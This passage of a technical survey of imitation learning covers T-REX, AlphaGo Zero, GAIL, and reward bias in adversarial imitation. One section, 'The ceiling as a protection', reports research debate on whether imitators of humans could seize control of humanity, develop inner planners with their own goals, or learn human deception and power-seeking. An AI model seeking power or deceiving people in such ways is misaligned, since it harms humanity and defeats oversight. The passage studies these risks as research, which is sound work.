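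The method also had some success with human demonstrations and rankings. When T-REX learned from novice human players, it beat the best of them in three of five games. It failed in Ms. Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while pursuing several goals. When paid online workers ranked the original demonstrations, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, only 59% of the workers' comparisons were correct, and T-REX scored almost nothing.

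Many rewards can fit the same ranking, and the network may learn one that merely correlated with success in the demonstrations. In Pong, all the demonstrators lost, and the better ones took longer to lose. The learned reward favored long games without a clear winner. Even a high score doesn't prove that the network inferred the demonstrator's aim. In Q*bert, the inferred reward predicted the true score poorly, yet this game has the most striking result in the table. The learner had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained and which happened to score real points.

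### Learning from the true score

A Go program does not need to infer the aim of the game, because the rules determine who has won. The first versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo nevertheless began with imitation. A network learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself, and a search program used it to look ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human data may impose a ceiling on performance, and described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

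AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and gives each move $a$ a probability $p_a$. It also gives a number $v$, its forecast of the result. During training, the program explored 1,600 continuations before every move. It favored moves that the network rated highly, that it had seldom tried, or that had led to good positions. The share of the search that went to each move gave a new set of probabilities, $\pi_a$, usually better than the network's own. After the game, with the result $z$ equal to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training reduced

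$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where the last term discourages large parameters.

The middle term is the behavior cloning loss, with the program's own search as the expert. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates a teacher that is always somewhat ahead of it, because a better network improves the search. The first term supplies the actual result of the game, which the search needs to learn to tell good positions from bad ones.

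For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human amateur games. This network chose the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger version after 40 days. But when both played with search, AlphaGo Zero overtook the player trained on human games within 24 hours of training. As in the driving experiments with extra inputs, the model that better predicted the expert performed worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played previously unknown variations more often.

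These are the ratings of the successive programs, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | At the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | At the start | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | At the start | 4,858 |
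| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, and the 40-day version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. Both opponents had improved through self-play, so neither was a pure imitator. AlphaGo Master is the closer comparison because it used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero. But it relied on hand-designed inputs as well as human games, so the human games may account for only part of the gap.

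*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) reports that the original AlphaGo's networks could match the best search programs of the time without looking ahead. One of those programs, Crazy Stone, has a rating of about 1,900 in a chart by DeepMind (2017), over 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

Of the three ways to surpass the teacher, this is the most powerful and the most demanding. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. It had a perfect simulator and an undisputed score, and few tasks outside games offer either.

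### The ceiling as a protection

No demonstrator had shown the Q*bert trick or AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences. Surprises like these are welcome in a game, but some researchers think very capable AI systems would be safer if they stayed within the range of human behavior. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation on these grounds in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator, they conclude, would probably imitate people too well to seize control and let humanity die out.

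An imitator can still go wrong where it has little data. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that asks the demonstrator what to do in such cases. It keeps a collection of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator's choices well. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of asking.

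For example, one candidate might give left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with 0.3 and asks with 0.2. If any leading candidate gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without asking.

Earlier theory, including DAgger's, assumed that the learner could restart the task many times. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption because a learner that wrecks its only car cannot try again. They prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help less and less often, and that events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator's control remain unlikely. In a toy simulation, an imitator chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 490 times in roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

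"Extremely unlikely" is a strict condition. With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, an initial weight of 10% on the true model of the demonstrator and a cutoff of 0.001 for leading candidates, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about $10^{-345{,}000}$. The guarantee is more useful for things the demonstrator would never do, where the bound is zero. It lapses if the true model drops out of the leading candidates, which has a chance of up to 1%. It also requires the true model to be in the collection, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

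The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's objection concerns imitators that cannot match the person they copy. In *Against mimicry*, he grants that building a system which "never does anything you wouldn't do" would be a simple way to rule out most catastrophes. He then imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the rest of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

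By many measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. It then does what the person does in 5% of cases, whereas a slow success never matches anything. A standard measure of how far the robot's behavior departs from the person's is

$$\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ are the probabilities that the robot and the person produce outcome $x$. Constant failure gives $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3$, and any chance of a slow success makes the sum infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. With $p$ and $q$ exchanged, as in behavior cloning, the sum is infinite for every policy that the robot has, so it gives no reason to prefer success.

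The person wants the robot to do something the person never does. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee humanlike behavior and that we wouldn't want it to. He thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximizing something, such as an inferred reward or a rater's score, but this brings back the dangers that imitation was supposed to avoid.

A good imitation might also be dangerous. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that people make decisions partly by planning, so a network that copies their decisions well has probably learned to plan. That inner planner might pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter reject this argument and five others. In one of those five, a part of the network that decides what to pay attention to seizes control of the world to make better predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected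 the computation it belongs to. A model of the world limited to that computation is simpler and explains its experience equally well, so it has no reason to model its choices as affecting anything outside.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that a system trained on human text learns people's tendencies to preserve themselves, seek power and deceive one another, along with their useful habits. Such a system imitates a huge range of people, and the context determines which kind of person it resembles at a given moment, but developers cannot anticipate every context. They also cannot count on the system to be truthful, because it learns what people would say, and people can be mistaken or lie.

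Bengio and colleagues also doubt that the ceiling exists. A system trained on nearly everything people have written can draw on more knowledge than any one person has. It can use software tools, act much faster than people and run as millions of copies that exchange information quickly. Even if each step resembled something a person might do, the system could achieve more than any person or group could.

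This last point bears on Cohen and Hutter's premise. No human has ever taken control of humanity, but this may be due to restraint, a lack of means, or both. An imitator learns from records of people with ordinary human powers, which contain few clues to what those people would do with much greater powers.

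## Generative adversarial imitation learning on simulated bodies

Unlike T-REX, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. But it has to search for a reward under which the expert outperforms every other policy, and that search takes a lot of computation. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) showed how to learn the policy that such a reward would produce, without completing the search. Their method, usually called GAIL, trains the policy against a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the learner's behavior from the expert's. They tested it mostly on simulated bodies that had to run, hop or walk.

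### Finding a reward that explains the expert

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. They did not know how to weigh the things that matter to a driver, but they could list them: collisions, the choice of lane, the distance to the next car. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of these features in state $s$, and the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$ with unknown weights $w$, then a policy's expected total reward is

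$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ again makes later steps count for less. The vector $\mu(\pi)$ records how much of each feature the policy collects. If the learner collects the same amounts as the expert, the two earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so the learner never has to find the true ones.

Their algorithm works like this:

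1. Start with a random policy and measure its $\mu$.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If even the widest margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, from courteous to deliberately ramming other cars. After 30 rounds per style, the learned policies drove recognizably like the demonstrations. In the ramming style, the researcher was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy 13%. The weights on collisions were negative for the courteous policy and positive for the ramming policy.

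Many policies can match the expert's features equally well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved this ambiguity by choosing the most random behavior that matches those features. The probability of a path with total reward $R$ is then proportional to $e^R$. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits every behavior, because it would make all paths equally likely.

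They applied this to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The average was 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

### Reinforcement learning inside a loop

The simulated car and the road network were both easy problems to solve once the reward was fixed. The car had five possible actions and a constant speed. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but a map gave the result of every turn. The learner has no equivalent of that map for Humanoid, the most complex body in the GAIL experiments. The policy receives 376 numbers and sets 17 continuous controls, and the learner has to find out by trial what the controls do. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning*, note that most inverse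 reinforcement learning before GAIL relied on a model of the environment.

Step 4 takes most of the computation. A reward explains the expert only if no other policy gets a higher reward under it. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) point out in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that most algorithms check this by running reinforcement learning on each candidate reward. A single run on Humanoid takes tens of millions of steps, so 30 rounds at 75 million steps each would take more than two billion.

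In bad cases, even one round takes too much practice to be feasible. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a branching tree in which the expert always goes left. The candidate reward may put a bonus on a random branch tip, and the learner has to search the whole tree to find it. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million tips. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the practice required can grow exponentially with the horizon. They find it odd to turn the fairly easy problem of copying an expert into repeatedly solving a harder one.

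### Occupancy measures

Ho and Ermon's way around the loop starts from a different description of a policy. Instead of listing what the policy does in each state, it records how often the policy ends up in each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

This is the *occupancy measure*. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot is certain to be in state $s$ at steps 0 and 2 only, taking action $a$ both times, then $\rho(s,a) = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81$. Multiplying the values by $1-\gamma$ makes them add up to 1, so they can be read as frequencies.

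Let $c(s,a)$ be the *cost* of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The expected total cost of a policy is then $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, where $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total cost for any choice of $c$.

The values of $\rho$ fully determine the policy. If $\rho(s,\text{left})$ is 3 and $\rho(s,\text{right})$ is 1, the policy goes left in $s$ three times out of four. But not every set of values is possible, because a robot can't, for example, spend time at the shelf without passing through the states that lead there.

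Behavior cloning depends only on the split between left and right in states the expert visited. The occupancy measure also includes how often the learner reaches those states, so it reflects distribution shift.

### Swapping the order of the search

Ho and Ermon wrote both halves of the problem in terms of one expression:

$$V(\pi, c) = -H(\pi) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

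The sum is the learner's total cost minus the expert's. The policy's *entropy*, $H(\pi)$, measures how random its actions are and plays the same role as in the taxi model. The *regularizer*, $\psi(c)$, penalizes cost functions. Without it, an unrestricted cost function could fit chance details of a small set of demonstrations.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the cost function that maximizes $V$ when the learner uses the best policy for that cost. Under such a cost function, even the learner's best policy does badly compared with the expert. Reinforcement learning then keeps this cost function fixed and finds the policy that minimizes $V$.

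The expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so the order of the search doesn't matter. One can put the policy first and let the worst cost function for that policy answer it. The highest value that the cost terms can reach is

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E) = \max_c\left[\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\,c - \psi(c)\right],$$

and the policy that comes out of the whole two-stage procedure is the one that minimizes

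$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E).$$

So inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, with $\psi^*$ measuring the distance. Anyone who wants only the policy can choose $\psi$ and minimize this distance directly, without searching for a final cost function.

### Choosing the penalty

With no penalty, the learner has to match the expert exactly. If it visits some state-action pair even slightly more often than the expert did, the cost there can be made arbitrarily high, and $\psi^*$ is infinite. Exact matching would be fine with unlimited data, but four demonstrations of 50 steps contain only 200 pairs, and a body with continuous joint angles will almost never return to exactly the same one. The learner would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do in those 200 steps.

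Abbeel and Ng's method corresponds to the opposite choice, a penalty of zero for weighted sums of a few features and infinity for every other cost function. If the weights have length at most 1, the distance is

$$\left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{E}[f(s,a)] \,\right\rVert_2 ,$$

the gap between the learner's and the expert's feature totals. This scales to large problems, and Ho and colleagues had used it to train neural networks with over 600 inputs. But it cannot detect a difference that the features don't record. If the only feature is speed, a policy that sprints half the time and stands still for the rest can match a steady walker perfectly.

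For GAIL, Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows any shape of cost function but does not demand an exact match. They required the cost to be negative everywhere and set

$$\psi(c) = \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[-c(s,a) - \log\left(1-e^{c(s,a)}\right)\right].$$

The penalty is averaged over the expert's data and becomes large when the expert's own actions have a cost close to zero, the highest cost allowed. A state-action pair from the expert with a cost of −0.69 contributes 1.39 to the average, while one with a cost of −0.01 contributes 4.62.

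This formula looks arbitrary until one puts it into the definition of $\psi^*$. The expert's cost appears there once as $-c$ and once, from the penalty, as $+c$, so it cancels. What is left is

$$\max_{c<0}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_E\left[\log\left(1-e^{c(s,a)}\right)\right].$$

Now write $D = e^c$. Because $c$ is negative, $D$ lies between 0 and 1, and the expression becomes

$$\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_E[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

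This is the standard objective for training a classifier on two groups of examples, where $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner. Finding the worst cost function therefore becomes training a discriminator, a task neural networks do well, and the cost is $\log D$.

For given occupancy measures, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)},$$

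and putting it back into the objective gives, up to a constant, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. To calculate this distance, one takes the average $m$ of the two distributions, measures how far each of them is from $m$ with the formula $\sum q\log(q/p)$ from Christiano's block-stacking example, and adds the results. It is zero only when the learner matches the expert exactly.

Since each distribution overlaps with the average, the divergence is always finite, with a maximum of $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. But if the discriminator receives only the outcomes, GAIL's objective would also train the block-stacking robot to fail, because the divergence is about 1.19 for a robot that always knocks the blocks over and the full 1.39 for one that always succeeds slowly.

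Any two behaviors that don't overlap score 1.39, whether they are a centimeter or a meter apart. Some later methods use the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far one distribution must move to match the other. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of distance as the central question once imitation is framed as a matching problem.

### A worked example

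Suppose there are just two state-action pairs, A and B. The expert's frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner's are 0.5 and 0.5. The best discriminator is

$$D(A) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.8} = 0.385, \qquad D(B) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.2} = 0.714.$$

The costs are the logarithms of these numbers, −0.96 for A and −0.34 for B. A has the lower cost, so the learner shifts toward it. If the learner's frequencies become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence falls from 0.101 to 0.048.

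The costs are only useful for a small change in the learner's behavior. If they stayed fixed, the learner would do best by choosing A every time, which overshoots the expert's 0.8. A retrained discriminator would then give $D(A) = 1/1.8 = 0.556$, while $D(B)$ would drop to zero because only the expert would still choose B. The cost of B would fall sharply, leading the learner to choose B more often. At frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, $D$ is 0.5 for both pairs, both cost −0.69, and the learner has nothing to gain by changing how often it chooses each.

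In a real task, the learner cannot set its frequencies directly, so it has to practice to find out which actions bring it to A more often.

### The algorithm

The full objective adds an optional bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_E[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The discriminator's training raises this number and the policy's training lowers it. Both are neural networks, and they start with random parameters. Ho and Ermon repeat four steps:

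1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator a little, so that $D$ goes up on the learner's pairs and down on the expert's.
3. Give every pair in the new trajectories the cost $\log D(s,a)$, and for each action add up the discounted costs from that step onward. Call the total $Q(s,a)$.
4. Change the policy a little, so that actions with a low $Q$ become more probable.

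The total in step 3 penalizes an action for the states it leads to. Suppose a hopping robot leans forward slightly too far and falls ten steps later. The lean itself may look much like the expert's. But the expert was never on the ground, so the discriminator easily classifies the states after the fall as the learner's, and their costs are close to zero, the maximum. The lean therefore gets a high $Q$ and becomes less probable.

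For step 4, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the average change in action probabilities across the sampled states in each update. Ho and colleagues had adopted it because estimates of the direction of improvement from a limited number of trajectories are very noisy, and a long step in a wrong direction can ruin a policy. In GAIL, short steps also let the discriminator keep up with the policy. GAIL does not run reinforcement learning to completion in any round, so it avoids the computationally intensive inner loop.

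GAIL takes its name from *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs, in which one network generates images, for example, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator's gradients can be backpropagated through a generated image to train the network that made it. In imitation learning, the policy's trajectories also depend on an environment whose dynamics are unknown, so gradients can't pass through it, and GAIL needs reinforcement learning to train the policy.

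### Two conventions for the discriminator

In Ho and Ermon's paper, $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the *learner*. Many other papers do the opposite. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) follows the usual GAN convention, where $D$ is the probability that an example is real, which in imitation means it came from the expert. The discriminator in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also gives expert behavior higher scores.

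With the reversed discriminator $D' = 1 - D$, the cost $\log D$ becomes $\log(1-D')$, and the matching reward is $-\log(1-D')$. In the example, $D'$ is 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B, and the rewards are still 0.96 and 0.34. Combining the cost formula from one paper with the discriminator from another that uses the opposite convention would train the learner to avoid whatever the expert does.

### What happens to the reward

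GAIL does not produce a usable reward function. When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every action gets the same reward. A driver's preference for fast roads, for example, remains implicit in the learned policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore classes GAIL as an imitation algorithm.

Finn and colleagues showed how to keep it. Their discriminator receives the probability $q$ that the policy gives to a whole trajectory, and only has to learn a cost $C$ for the trajectory:

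$$D' = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{-C}}{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{-C} + q}.$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The discriminator is optimal when $e^{-C}/Z$ equals the expert's probability for the trajectory, whatever the learner is doing. Training a discriminator of this form is mathematically the same as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so the two fields arrived at the same method separately.

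They also offer a reason to prefer adversarial training when the policy is too simple to reproduce everything the expert does. An expert might pass an obstacle on either side, while the learner can only spread its actions around one direction. Training the learner to maximize the probability of the recordings then makes it often steer into the middle. A discriminator would quickly detect steering into the middle, which the expert never does, and this pushes the learner to settle for one side, losing variety but avoiding the obstacle.

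### Nine tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three are small, classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and rocking a car out of a valley (Mountain Car). In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In the other five, a simulated body has to move forward. These bodies are HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid.

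Each task has a known score, which the researchers used to train the experts by reinforcement learning and to grade the results. They trained the imitators without the score, using 1 to 25 demonstrations, or 80 to 240 for Humanoid, each about 50 state-action pairs long.

The experiments compared GAIL with three other methods. The first was behavior cloning, with 30% of the state-action pairs held out to decide when to stop training. The other two, both from Ho and colleagues, trained in the simulator for as long as GAIL but were limited to cost functions built from fixed features. Feature expectation matching (FEM) minimizes the overall gap between the learner's and the expert's average features, while game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL) minimizes the largest gap in any single feature. All the policies used the same neural network architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units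 each.

These are the average scores with the fewest demonstrations tested, on a scale where random actions get 0% and the expert 100%:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 29% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Acrobot | 1 | 56% | 54% | 95% | 98% |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 62% | 98% | 83% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4% | 21% | 27% | 101% |
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 100% | 86% | 101% |
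| Walker | 4 | 0% | 54% | 74% | 73% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | −46% | −132% | 76% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 53% | 53% | 107% |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | not listed | not listed | −61% |

GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in every test except Reacher with four demonstrations. On Humanoid it matched or beat the expert's average with every amount of data, while cloning reached only 59% with 240 demonstrations. The expert averaged 9,575 points on Humanoid with a standard deviation of 1,751, while the GAIL policy trained on 240 demonstrations averaged 10,362 with a standard deviation of 61. The policy may have smoothed out the expert's occasional failures, much as the chess models did at low temperature.

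Cloning caught up on some bodies when it had more data. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 84% on HalfCheetah, 95% on Hopper and 77% on Ant. On Walker, it scored 89% with 11 demonstrations but only 24% with 25, which is hard to explain except by chance in training. Each score for the five moving bodies is an average over 50 attempts by a single trained policy, whereas the researchers trained seven policies each for the four smaller tasks. Small differences between methods on the moving bodies therefore mean little, but the gap on Humanoid is much harder to attribute to chance because it appears at all three amounts of data.

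GAIL differed from cloning in having both a discriminator and a great deal of practice. FEM and GTAL had the same practice, so comparing GAIL with them is a better test of the discriminator. On Hopper and the three classic control tasks, the fixed features of FEM and GTAL were often good enough. FEM was even slightly ahead of GAIL on Mountain Car with most amounts of data, although the paper's text puts GAIL first on all the classic tasks. On Ant, both FEM and GTAL did worse than random actions, and more demonstrations did not help. On Humanoid, they stayed near 50%. GAIL's ability to learn a cost function of any shape mattered more on the more complicated bodies.

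On Reacher, cloning needed less data than GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random, and a small bonus for randomness raised its score only to 28%. With 11 demonstrations, both methods scored about 95%. A likely reason is that small mistakes are easy to recover from on Reacher. An arm that drifts slightly off course can still reach the target, whereas a hopping robot that loses its balance falls over. When errors hardly compound, there is little for practice to correct, and the discriminator only adds noise.

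### The cost in practice

GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed but still requires a lot of practice. It took a number of steps comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts on the true score. The three classic control tasks took 1.5 million steps each, Reacher 10 million, four of the moving bodies 25 million each, and Humanoid 75 million. For Humanoid with 80 demonstrations, that is nearly 19,000 steps of practice for every step the expert demonstrated. A real robot choosing 20 actions a second would need 43 days of nonstop practice to take that many steps, and it would fall often under the early policies.

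Some of this comes from not querying the expert. Ho and Ermon explain that their method explores at random to find out which actions bring it closer to the expert's occupancy measure, while DAgger can query the expert for those actions. They expected that combining expert queries with a learned model of the environment would eventually require the least expert data and interaction with the environment.

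They also suggested an easier improvement, starting from a cloned policy instead of a random one, but this helped very little. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, cite four studies in which the cloned policy quickly got worse once adversarial training began. Their analysis traces the problem to the discriminator, which still starts out random even when the policy starts out good, so the policy is first trained on meaningless feedback.

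Their solution takes the first reward from the cloned policy too. Suppose the expert prefers actions with higher long-term value, choosing action $a$ with probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, where $V(s)$ is the value of the state and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for the action plus the expected value of the next state $s'$. Then

$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

Over a whole attempt, the $V$ terms cancel in expectation, except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The logarithm of the expert's action probability therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. The cloned policy already provides an estimate of this logarithm. Xu and colleagues report that starting this way beats existing adversarial methods, though the policy still needs practice afterwards.

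Another way to reduce practice is to begin some attempts partway through a demonstration, so that the learner doesn't have to reach the interesting states on its own. Swamy and colleagues prove that this can reduce the practice needed from exponential in the horizon to polynomial. But a learner that always begins in the expert's states gets too little experience of its own mistakes, and in the worst case its error again grows with the square of the horizon, so they mix these starts with ordinary ones. The method requires a simulator that can be set to any state, since a real humanoid can't be started in mid-stride.

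Existing theory does not guarantee in general that this practice reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, cloning's error already shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ demonstrations, without any practice. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier adversarial methods for similarly general policies. Their error is guaranteed to shrink only with the square root of both the demonstrations and the practice, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as much of each.

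Zhou and colleagues prove that twice as much is enough, even for experts who act partly at random, if the method penalizes both large rewards and policies that differ from a reference policy. Their guarantee applies to the error with those penalties included, so it is not directly comparable with the others. If the reference policy is completely random, the policy penalty amounts to GAIL's bonus for randomness, which Ho and Ermon switched off in eight of their nine tasks.

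## How adversarial imitation fared in large tests

The bonus for randomness is one of dozens of settings in an adversarial imitation method. Researchers who tried to improve on GAIL often changed several settings at once, which made it hard to tell which change had helped. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built more than 50 of these settings into one program and trained over 500,000 agents with different combinations.

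The researchers used ten tasks. Five were HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each counted twice, once with human demonstrations and once with program-made ones. Each learner received 11 demonstrations, thinned to every 20th state-action pair. The researchers picked settings at random for the first 120,000 agents, dropped the clearly bad options and trained another 250,000 or more with the rest. They judged each option by the score that the best 5% of its agents reached, which is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random combinations.

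### A discriminator that wins too easily

If $D$ is the probability that a state-action pair came from the *expert*, as in most of the later papers, GAIL's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. The learner can improve only while the discriminator is somewhat uncertain. If two actions have $D = 0.4$ and $D = 0.3$, their rewards are 0.51 and 0.36, so training favors the first. But 11 thinned demonstrations of a running body contain only about 550 pairs, and a large discriminator network can memorize them and classify everything else as the learner's. If the two actions then have $D = 0.002$ and $D = 0.001$, their rewards are about 0.002 and 0.001, a difference too small to detect amid the noise in training.

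Training is also unstable because each update to the discriminator changes the reward for behavior the policy has only just learned.

The usual remedy is to restrict the discriminator. In the large study, the best method overall was spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change when its input changes. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, came close. These two standard techniques from supervised learning did as well as a penalty designed specifically for adversarial training. On the four easier bodies, learners did very well without any of these restrictions. Without them, the discriminator worked best when it learned 100 to 300 times more slowly than the policy.

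### Rewards for staying alive

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, drew attention to a different problem, *reward bias*. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and gives $D = 0.5$ to everything. These are the total rewards for a short and a long attempt under two common formulas:

$$-\log(1-D):\quad 10 \text{ steps} \to +6.9, \qquad 100 \text{ steps} \to +69$$

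$$\log D:\quad 10 \text{ steps} \to -6.9, \qquad 100 \text{ steps} \to -69$$

The always-positive reward formula favors staying alive and the always-negative one favors ending the episode early, whatever the expert did. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with the positive formula and a discriminator whose output was constant. The policy used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavior cloning. Episodes in Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid end when the body falls, so some of GAIL's success on these tasks may be due to the sign of its reward.

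Training the discriminator doesn't remove the bias. In a small example from the same paper, the expert goes from a start to a halfway point and then to the goal. The learner takes the same route but returns once from the halfway point to the start before finishing. The best discriminator gives the step back to the start a reward of zero, because the expert never takes it. It gives 0.69 for each step from the start to the halfway point and 1.10 for the step to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the detour earns a discounted total of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the direct route.

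A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner may learn to end the attempt to avoid them.

All three formulas implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an attempt ends. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) replaces this zero with a learned reward. It adds an artificial *absorbing state* to each recording and each attempt that ends, and the discriminator scores this state like any other. The learner receives that score at every later step, forever. With $D = 0.5$ everywhere, an attempt receives a discounted total of $0.69/(1-0.99) \approx 69$ regardless of when it ends. In the detour example, going back delays the rewards that follow the goal by two steps, so the direct route has a higher total. If the expert never falls, the discriminator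 learns that only the learner reaches the absorbing state after a fall, so the rewards for falling stay near zero.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, using demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. With the positive formula and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. DAC quickly learned the task. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the bias on their tasks with variable-length attempts. Without an absorbing state, the positive formula did much better than the others, and adding one removed the advantage.

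### Reusing old practice

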